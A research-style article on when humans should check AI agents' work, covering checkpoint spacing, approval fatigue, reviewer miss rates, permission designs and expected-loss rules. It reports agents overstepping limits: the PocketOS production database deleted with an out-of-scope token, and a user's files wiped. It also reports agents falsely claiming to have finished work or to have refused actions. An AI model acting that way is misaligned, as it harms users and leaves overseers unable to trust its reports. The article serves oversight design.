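### The experiment with 48 people

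For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent so that its speed and mistakes would be the same for everyone. The 48 participants came from a university community, and 85% of them used language models at least weekly. Each participant did a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking-game task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had different content, such as office supplies and fitness items, but the mistake was in the same place. The experimenters varied the order of the tasks and the two methods. They also added a seventh run without a mistake, so that participants wouldn't expect one every time.

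The planted mistakes copied real failures. In the shopping task the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, and in the cooking game it went to the wrong ingredient dispenser. At each check, participants compared a list of the agent's actions with screenshots and clicked on the first wrong one.

| Task | Actions | Success rate per action | Seconds per action | Average with one check at the end (s) | Average with the model's checks (s) | Time saved |
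|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 | 272.9 | 225.3 | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 | 233.3 | 215.9 | 7.5% |
| Cooking game | 16 | 93% | 10 | 313.5 | 264.5 | 15.6% |
| All tasks | | | | 264.7 | 228.9 | 13.5% |

Participants spent more time confirming in total when they had more checks, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the most recent actions. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing work.

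The time saved depended heavily on where the mistake was. The model's checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. As with the wrong configuration file, an early check limits how much work builds on an early mistake. If only the last action is wrong, the agent redoes one action with or without the earlier checks, so they save no time.

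In the survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Some participants had been confused when they saw a wrong result and didn't know which action to look at first. Most said the extra checks hadn't disrupted their work.

The checks people wanted didn't always match the error rates. One participant wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final one for adding groceries to a cart, although shopping had the highest error rate per action of the three tasks. Another compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work she would want to see until she trusted them. The model can space checks further apart as an agent proves reliable, but the experiment used a fixed success rate for each task.

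### How far to trust the 13.5%

The experiment shows that some checks before the end can save time, but it doesn't show that the model's intervals were the best. Participants never tried a check after every action, a single check halfway through or any other simple rule.

Zhou and colleagues compared more schedules in simulations, with 5,000 runs for each. They placed checks at random, varying the average number from about one in total to one per action. The model's schedule was faster than the best random one in all three tasks, but only slightly, even though it had the advantage that the simulated errors and times followed the assumptions used to calculate it. The best random schedules used about as many checks as the model's, so getting the number roughly right seems to matter more than placing the checks exactly.

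The mistakes in the experiment were also more regular than real ones. Every pair of runs in the comparison seems to have contained one planted mistake. If actions succeeded at the rates in the table, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only slow those runs down. But real first mistakes would tend to come early, where checks help most. In a 12-action task with a 91% success rate per action, the first mistake falls in the first four actions 31% of the time, in the middle four 22% and in the last four 15%. If the extra checks slow a run without mistakes by 4.5%, as they did a run with a late mistake, the average saving is roughly 7%. Runs with several mistakes would raise it.

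Some of the reported time may have been calculated rather than measured. Six runs averaging 247 seconds take nearly 25 minutes, yet a session lasted only about 15. Perhaps the simulation sped up the agent's work on the screen, and the analysis counted it at the assumed 10 or 20 seconds per action. If so, much of the saving would follow from the assumed speeds and the positions of the planted mistakes, because the agent's working time makes up 78% of the total. The time people took to confirm and diagnose, about 54 seconds per run, would still have been measured.

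The numbers for the cooking game also don't quite agree. The overall statistical test implies 48 pairs of runs for each task, but the cooking game's own test implies 41, and the overall averages match the separate ones only if the game had about 22. This makes little difference to the main result, because the saving is 13.9% when the three tasks are weighted equally.

### Adding a five-minute wait

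The participants were already sitting at the screen when the agent stopped, so they didn't have to notice a request, come back from a meeting or remember what the task was about. The experiment therefore didn't measure the time and effort these steps take, which matter most in move-and-wait.

In their simulations of image editing, Zhou and colleagues assumed that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting an action takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds. For a 12-action task with a 91% success rate, the equation then puts a check about every four actions. Compared with a single check at the end, the two extra checks take 20 seconds and save about 56 seconds of inspecting and redoing.

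(With one mistake at a random place, as in the experiment, these times imply a net saving of about 32 seconds. The people who did the editing task saved 17. The forecast is only approximate, because the experimenters updated the confirmation and diagnosis times as the study went on.)

If each check also involved a five-minute wait, the two extra checks would take more than ten minutes and save only 56 seconds. Even checking after every action would save no more than about 80 seconds of inspecting and redoing, which is less than a single extra wait. The best schedule for this task would then be a single check at the end, which most participants disliked.

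This applies to short tasks whose mistakes are easy to repair. As a task gets longer, the work that an early mistake can spoil grows faster than the number of actions, and beyond some length an extra five-minute wait becomes worthwhile.

### More reliable agents

The experiment's success rates came from trial runs with 2025 agents, and agents have improved since. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate on a 16-action editing task. At 70% or below, the model put a check after nearly every action. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final check remained.

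With the editing times above and a 99% success rate, a second check halfway through the 16 actions would take 10 seconds and save about 8, so it isn't quite worth adding. A longer task would need more checks even with the same agent. For 160 actions, the equation gives one check about every 12 or 13 actions.

An agent's success rate can also vary within a task, which an average doesn't show. In another simulation, the first five actions each succeeded 90% of the time, actions 6 to 9 succeeded 75% of the time, and the next seven succeeded 95% of the time. The model's checks were closer together during actions 6 to 9. An agent that is usually reliable may still need a check around the few actions it often gets wrong, but placing that check requires knowing which actions those are.

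### Later studies of when to check

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in 2026 or tested several checkpoint frequencies on people. The closest later work on timing, *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026), is about where a person should place a fixed number of reviews.

In their model, the reviewer reads the whole draft each time, so a late review takes longer than an early one. They prove that the gaps between reviews should therefore never get shorter as the work goes on. If reading took no time, the gaps should be nearly equal. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues let the confirmation time rise from 5 seconds at the first action to 12.5 seconds at the sixteenth, the best points to check moved further apart towards the end.

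Luo and Ding tested their idea on 40 related-work sections for research papers and ten web pages. An agent produced each in ten stages, with three reviews. Language models acted as the reviewers and scored the results out of 10. Luo and Ding measured how much the reviewers had to read by the length of the reviewed drafts for the related-work sections, and by the sum of the reviewed stages' numbers for the web pages.

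| Stages reviewed | Paper score | Paper reading cost | Web page score | Web page reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Every schedule of three reviews scored better than no reviews. For the papers, timing made almost no difference to the score, since the five averages were within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Reviewing early mainly reduced the amount of reading. Timing mattered more for the web pages, where reviewing only the first three stages gave the worst score of the five schedules. The experiment is a weak test of the theorem because four of the five schedules have gaps between reviews that never shrink, including the one Luo and Ding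 call uniform, with reviews at stages 2, 5 and 8.

The kind of supervision may make a larger difference. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took problematic actions less often when supervision was based on a plan, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much. This suggests that a check before the agent starts can prevent errors that would be hard to repair at later checks, although the study didn't vary how often people checked.

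Developers also seem to want checks that depend on what the agent is doing. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan. Checks at fixed intervals would catch such a departure only at the next scheduled stop.

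Like Zhao and colleagues' formula, the scheduling model assumes that every check finds the mistake. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants had a screenshot of every action when they looked for a planted error. Real errors can be harder to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed display of an agent's steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how often they found the defect varied a great deal.

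## Do people catch fewer errors when they review longer runs?

A larger step size could raise or lower the number of faulty runs a reviewer misses. People who have to approve something every few seconds may start clicking "allow" without reading. People who review a long run have more to read, and the first mistake is harder to find.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. A single task, such as reworking an application's login code, can trigger dozens of approval requests, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes reports from users who turned approvals off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

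Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't show that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex, of which 720 would have needed a person's permission. A second model reviewed those 720 and refused seven. If its decisions were roughly right, a person who approved all 720 requests without reading them would have made the correct decision about 99% of the time.

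An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A developer who approved all 60 actions in the earlier example would pass 50 requests within a single task.

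The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People who click quickly may also see more requests in a session, so those who got past 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Fatigue also can't fully explain why so few testers caught the dangerous command, since about five in six approved it even early in a session.

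Reviewers of finished code also approve more often as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project). Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects stayed level or fell.

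Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who simply trusted the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely. But a reviewer who finds fewer problems also has less to write, and the agents received updates during the study. Without a measure of code quality, we can't tell from the comments whether the reviewers had become careless.

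In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Frequent approval requests can also lead people to remove the checkpoints, so a developer who starts with a step size of 1 may end up with none. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything.

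Approvals are also a poor guide to how much an agent can be trusted. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A tool that lengthened an agent's runs after every few approvals could therefore be lengthening them because the reviewer was tired.

### Do fewer requests get more attention?

If fatigue is the problem, asking for approval less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested ways to ask less often with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

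One group was asked to approve every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model picked, including all seven that went too far. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask", so they still received an average of 10.9 requests.

| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
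| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Saw a model's selection | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 67% |

The first group spent about 8 seconds on each request. The second group had fewer requests and spent about 12 seconds on each, but didn't refuse more of the unrequested actions. The third group's high figure is harder to interpret, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see requests for it. Yan also added people to that group after the random assignment had ended. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, in which case reducing them to ten wouldn't relieve any.

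The information in a request seems to matter more than these differences in number. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people each made 12 approval decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. People approved 55% of the bad requests when they saw only a short description of the action, and took a median of 16 seconds to decide. They approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds when they saw the exact command, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps.

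Even the people with the short description refused 45% of the bad requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks and the proportion of bad requests both differed. People who find something wrong with every second request have a reason to keep reading, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Perhaps people read plans more carefully because they arrive less often and describe the work in terms people care about. But people may also reject a good plan because it made them think of something better.

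### More to read

There is less evidence on long runs. Nobody appears to have planted the same mistakes in agent runs of different lengths, such as 10, 40 and 100 actions, and counted how many of them reviewers caught.

Hossain and colleagues come closest to testing this, since some of their tasks had 12 steps and others had fewer. People who read the log approved 20 of 60 bad requests in the 12-step tasks and 19 of 60 in the shorter ones, so length made no visible difference. But 12 steps is a short run, and the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

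The clearest measurements on longer agent runs come from studies in which language models had to find the error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods identified the critical step in 35–50% of short runs and less than 15% of long ones. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a longer run has more steps to choose from. That problem applies less directly to a person who only has to decide whether to accept the run, but she also has to find the first mistake if she wants to keep the work before it.

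In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of developers said large changes or changes across many files were difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents write. These answers suggest that long runs are harder to review, but they don't measure how many more errors get through.

Programmers worried about long reviews well before AI agents existed. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account of a 2006 study at Cisco, advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once, because reviewers found far fewer defects per line above 200. Smart Bear, which sold a code-review tool, did the analysis. Defects found per line can fall because reviewers get tired, but also because large changes contain fewer defects per line to begin with.

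*First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a file's position in a review affects how often people find its defects. In the experiment, 106 people looked for two defects in different files. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half the reviewers found it when its file came first, about a quarter would find it when its file came last. Position made no difference for the other defect.

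The effect looks much smaller in ordinary code review. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined files that developers changed again in the next pull request. The share with bugs rose only from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. Reviewers also miss many bugs near the top of the list. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved.

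### A task of 420 actions

Suppose an agent has a 420-action task and gets 1% of its actions wrong. The reviewer sends back every run in which she notices an error to be redone, and never rejects a good one. How likely is the finished work to still contain an error?

As before, a run of $k$ actions is correct with probability $p = 0.99^k$. Let $m$ be the share of faulty runs that the reviewer misses. She accepts an attempt with probability $p + m(1-p)$, so the probability that an accepted run contains an error is

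$$s = \frac{m(1-p)}{p + m(1-p)}.$$

The task has $420/k$ runs, and the probability that at least one still contains an error after review is $1-(1-s)^{420/k}$. The miss rates in the table are assumptions.

| Share of faulty runs missed | Error survives with steps of 10 | Error survives with steps of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 36% | 40% |
| 30% | 73% | 77% |
| 50% | 89% | 90% |

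If the reviewer misses 10% of faulty runs whether they are 10 or 42 actions long, run length hardly matters for safety. With 10-action runs, she reviews about 46 in all, of which 4.4 are faulty on average, and she misses about 0.44 of those. With 42-action runs, she reviews about 14, of which 5.0 are faulty on average, and she misses about 0.5.

But suppose the longer runs are so tedious to read that she misses 30% of the faulty ones. Increasing the step size from 10 to 42 actions then raises the chance of a surviving error from 36% to 77%. If frequent requests make her careless instead, so that she misses 30% of the faulty short runs but only 10% of the long ones, the same increase lowers that chance from 73% to 40%. In this example, step size affects safety mainly through its effect on the reviewer.

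The longer steps would also save about two hours. If each action takes 10 seconds, each wait takes five minutes, and the reviewer misses 10% of faulty runs at either length, the task takes about three hours with 42-action steps and five hours with 10-action steps, not counting her reading time. For the longer steps to be as safe as the shorter ones, she would need to be only slightly more careful, missing 8.6% of faulty runs instead of 10%. She might manage that by spending some of the two saved hours reading.

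Longer runs may also help keep her alert. At a 1% error rate, one request in 100 contains an error if she reviews each action separately, compared with about one in ten for runs of 10 and one in three for runs of 42. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every third run is less likely to assume that the next one is fine. This is a guess based on the difference between Hossain's volunteers and Anthropic's testers, and nobody seems to have tested it with runs of different lengths.

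### Making a long run easier to review

Someone reviewing a run of 42 actions may have fewer than 42 things to read. If an agent edits the same file nine times, a *diff* (a list of the lines that differ between two versions) shows only the net change. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. But careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to reject risky actions. A diff also omits actions that don't change files, such as sending an email or reading a password.

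Grouping an agent's actions helps reviewers catch errors if each group has one purpose. Suppose an agent corrects a tax calculation and renames 300 variables. In a single diff, the three lines that change the calculation are easy to overlook. If the agent presents the two jobs separately, the reviewer can skim the renaming and study the calculation. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes research showing that unrelated changes in one pull request make reviewers more likely to miss defects.

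A reviewer can skip some reading by relying on tests if she knows what they check. In the online shop where the agent changed three expected tax amounts, "200 tests passed" would have hidden the mistake, but a diff of the test files would have shown it immediately, so it would make sense to put test changes at the top of any review.

A summary is the most obvious aid, and its form matters. In the second of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people used different displays to judge an agent's answers. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the process had looked reasonable. The list took longer to use, and each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

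The third study built the list into a full record of the agent's work and compared it with the record alone. Another 12 people found errors faster with the list, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, their average confidence that the answer was right was higher with the list, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

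The list could repeat the agent's mistakes, as can any summary based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement. In the first study, one person ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The problem is also common in programming, where 41% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

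An agent can also leave out the important part without writing anything false. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The file name and recipient are correct, but the reviewer can't tell from them that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

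The proposed solution is to build the summary from a separate record of what the agent's tools did, not the agent's description. The summary appears just above the approval buttons, shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and links to the recorded events. The reviewer also sees the user's original instruction, word for word. People with this display approved 24% of the bad requests, compared with 32.5% for people who had the same facts in a chronological log, and they decided about five seconds faster. The difference in approvals could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

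When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the display made no difference, and people approved seven of 30 such requests with either version. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files before reaching the auditor. Chains like that become more likely as runs get longer. The record can also be incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind the display on 120 violations, it missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge another six. Their study of reviewers used only correct statements, so we don't know how often people would notice a wrong one.

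## Which actions call for a checkpoint of their own?

A uniform step size treats every action alike. Suppose an agent has a 60-action job for an online shop, and action 50 emails invoices to 3,000 customers. With a step size of 20, the developer reviews the work after actions 20, 40 and 60, so she doesn't see the invoices until after they are sent. Only a uniform step size of 1, 7 or 49 would put a check just before the email. If she instead places her three checks after actions 25, 49 and 60, she can read the invoices before they go out without waiting any longer in total.

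Black's students, operating a delayed arm, carried an object across the table in large moves, then lined it up with many small ones. An agent can similarly take many actions between approvals when it can undo them, and stop for approval before an action with lasting consequences. The step size of 42 calculated earlier, for a 1% error rate and a five-minute wait, suits only reversible work, because it assumes that a rollback repairs every mistake.

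Unlike the developer, the students always knew roughly how far away the target was. An agent can take a consequential action at any point in a task, including one that nobody expected.

### Where rollback fails

If an agent emails 3,000 people the wrong invoices, it can send a correction, but they will still know what they read. If it pays the wrong supplier, the shop may depend on that supplier to return the money. If it deletes data, the shop can recover only what someone has backed up.

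Even changes to files on the developer's own computer can be hard to undo. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each message from the developer so that she can rewind to it. (Anthropic calls these saved states checkpoints, although the agent doesn't stop at them.) According to Anthropic, rewinding undoes edits that Claude Code made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made with shell commands, nor most edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a task. In the mode that accepts edits without asking, Claude Code can also run the shell command `rm` without approval, so it could delete a file in the project folder that rewinding might not bring back. A developer who uses version control could still restore the last version she saved there.

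An irreversible action can also limit what the agent can do next. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, gives the example of a travel agent that has to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If it cancels first and then finds the next flight full, the traveller has no seat. Looking up seats changes nothing, so the agent should do that before cancelling. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues more generally that the harm from an early irreversible mistake includes everything that follows from it.

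Some agents in *AgentAbstain* carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. It is therefore unwise to rely on an agent to stop itself or to report accurately whether it did. Software outside the agent should hold the action back until the person answers.

### A $5 check

A separate check before an action pays when

$$pL > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it goes ahead, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes of the developer's attention and her time is worth $60 an hour, so it costs $5. If the action has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $25, and she should check. If a mistake would cost $200, the expected loss is $1, and the agent should carry on. The break-even loss is $1,000.

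$L$ should include only losses that a later check couldn't prevent. A wrong price in a draft catalogue might cost the shop $5,000 if the shop publishes it, but if the developer will review the catalogue before then, an extra stop at the edit saves only a little rework.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose the agent issues 100 refunds, each with a 0.5% chance of a $200 mistake. Checking each refund separately would cost $500 to prevent an expected loss of $100. But if the developer can read the whole list in 15 minutes, one check costs $15 and is worth it.

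The rule holds only if the reviewer always catches the error. If she catches only a share $d$ of errors, the condition becomes $pdL > c$, and the $5,000 action is worth checking only if she catches at least 20% of them. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, 13.6% refused the dangerous command. At that rate, a $5 check would prevent an expected loss of only $3.40. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a log of earlier steps refused 67.5% of bad requests, which would make the same check worth about $17. Even a well-placed check can therefore waste money if the request contains too little information for the reviewer.

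The rule also assumes that she knows whether the probability of an error is above $c/L$, which is 0.1% for the $5,000 action. Rates this low are hard to establish. An agent with a 1% error rate still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without a mistake. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need a record of about 3,000 similar actions without an error. She won't have that record for most costly actions, so she will have to guess.

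Expected loss can also understate the danger of a rare disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1, so the rule would not justify a $5 check, even for a company that the loss would bankrupt. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on agents that act on stored information, adds a second condition. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is no more than a fixed limit or the expected loss from not acting, whichever is lower, and if the probability of a loss above the fixed limit is also small enough. The agent gathers more information first when the benefit justifies it.

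*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, in which the agent asks a person whenever an action is irreversible, exceeds a spending limit or has too low a chance of success. This rule is easier to apply because nobody has to put a price on a lost database. But the agent would have to ask before sending a thank-you email or making a doubtful edit that the developer could undo in seconds. Too many such stops would bring back approval fatigue.

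### What does the person approve?

A single approval can cover anything from one command to a finished job.

| What the person approves | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Claude Code's Manual mode | Every action may add a wait |
| A class of actions | A standing rule that allows one command | A harmful action may fit the rule |
| A whole plan | Claude Code's plan mode | The agent may depart from the plan |
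| A change of permissions | Codex asking to use the network | The agent can still do harm within its existing permissions |
| The finished result | Reading a diff after a run | Some actions are already beyond repair |

Most products combine several of these. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the agent may change files in the project folder and install software that the project already lists. By default, the reviewing model blocks production deployments, mass deletion on cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and dozens of other kinds of action.

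The developer can lift many of these blocks if she is specific. To let the agent overwrite a shared code history, for example, she must name the branch, not just say "You can force-push." Her approval normally covers one action. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval.

She can also add a checkpoint by telling the agent to wait for her review before deploying. The reviewing model treats that instruction as a block, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the block can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A rule written in the settings doesn't have this problem.

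Codex relies more on a boundary. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which the agent can work without asking. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder but must ask before editing anything outside it or using the network. It must also ask before any operation that a connected app labels as destructive.

Codex's defaults depend partly on whether the agent's edits can be undone. Codex recommends write access for folders under version control, where the developer can recover earlier versions, and read-only access for other folders. It also stops the agent from writing to the folder that holds the version history, so the agent can't easily destroy the records needed to undo its edits.

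Developers can send Codex's approval requests to a second model instead of answering them themselves. This model doesn't review routine actions inside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

These protections help only when they are switched on. The Russian news report *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных* (Antipov, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted almost all the files on one user's Mac. OpenAI found that the model had been trying to create a temporary folder, mistook the user's home folder for it and deleted the contents. The company linked such cases to full-access mode with both the sandbox and Auto-review turned off.

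Deleting a temporary folder is normally harmless, so a person might also have approved this deletion unless the request showed which folder would be deleted. For this reason, Claude Code's reviewing model blocks a forced deletion if the command refers to the folder through a variable whose value the model can't see. The agent has to write out the actual path before going ahead.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, lets developers require confirmation for a particular function. A person sees the function's name and the values the agent wants to use, then answers yes or no. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A standing approval should cover only a specific command or resource,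 because one that covered every deletion would let the agent delete anything without review.

AWS and Anthropic differ on how to decide which actions are risky. AWS wants the final decision to follow fixed rules, because a malicious web page that manipulates the agent could also persuade a reviewing model that a dangerous action is safe. Anthropic's Claude Code uses a reviewing model in auto mode, but its review requests leave out the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so they can't influence the reviewer directly.

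### Every consequential action, or the plan and the result?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues for keeping people in these decisions. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out things that only the person knows, so even a better model would lack them. Hidden instructions that mislead the agent may also mislead a model reviewing its actions. Of the 21 production systems the paper surveyed, 15 asked people to approve actions as they came up, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

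The survey dates from April 2026, and Claude Code's default mode now leaves most of those judgments to a model. The figures also show only that approvals were common, and the same paper describes those approvals as badly designed and a heavy burden on users.

That burden is the first reason to have people approve plans and outcomes. A person can't think carefully about hundreds of commands, but she can judge whether a plan makes sense and whether the result is what she wanted. Claude Code users reject plans at a much higher rate than permission requests, which is consistent with this view. The results that Chen, Zhang and colleagues got with plan-based supervision are also consistent with it.

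The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because a developer can approve a plan and still ask for a stop before the agent sends anything. The value of that second stop depends on how much she learns after the first. When she approves a plan to "email the invoices", the invoices don't exist yet, but just before the agent sends them, she can check the real amounts and addresses. If the plan already contains the exact text of one email and its recipient, a second approval adds little unless the agent changes something.

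The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Developers may relax the approval requirements and give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable.

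The expected-loss rule gives a rough estimate of how long that would take. The table assumes that a check costs $5 and catches every error, and that skipping it requires 95% confidence that the error rate is low enough.

| Loss from one mistake | Error rate below which a check no longer pays | Similar actions needed without an error |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.5% | About 120 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
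| $1 million | 0.0005% | About 600,000 |

An agent could build a good enough record within weeks to issue small refunds without approval, but hardly any company will see it correctly delete 600,000 production databases. The most damaging actions should therefore probably keep requiring approval however good the agent's record is, unless someone makes them less damaging.

The record also has to consist of verified results, not just approvals. It should be possible to tighten the requirements again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it later.

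### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

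The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder's account. The agent went looking for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to send one deletion command to Railway, which hosted the database.

Railway carried out the command at once, and the backups disappeared too. According to the founder's post, copied on Readwise, the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway later got everything back, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The lasting damage was therefore the outage and the disruption to the rental businesses.

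(Another developer was less lucky in July, when Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one. Backups restored only part of that data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.)

Checks at regular intervals would probably not have saved the PocketOS database. With a step size of 20, a stop has only a one-in-twenty chance of falling immediately before any given action. At an earlier stop, a reviewer might have noticed that the agent was searching for a token, but a review at the end would have come too late.

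Approving a plan would not have been enough either. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Abdelwahab thinks it decided partway through the task that a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem. A sensible plan for the staging task would not have mentioned deleting the production database, so approving it would have helped only if software had blocked any action outside the plan.

A checkpoint when the agent first tried to use the new token would have come in time. But PocketOS believed the token was only for managing domains, so whoever received the request might well have approved it.

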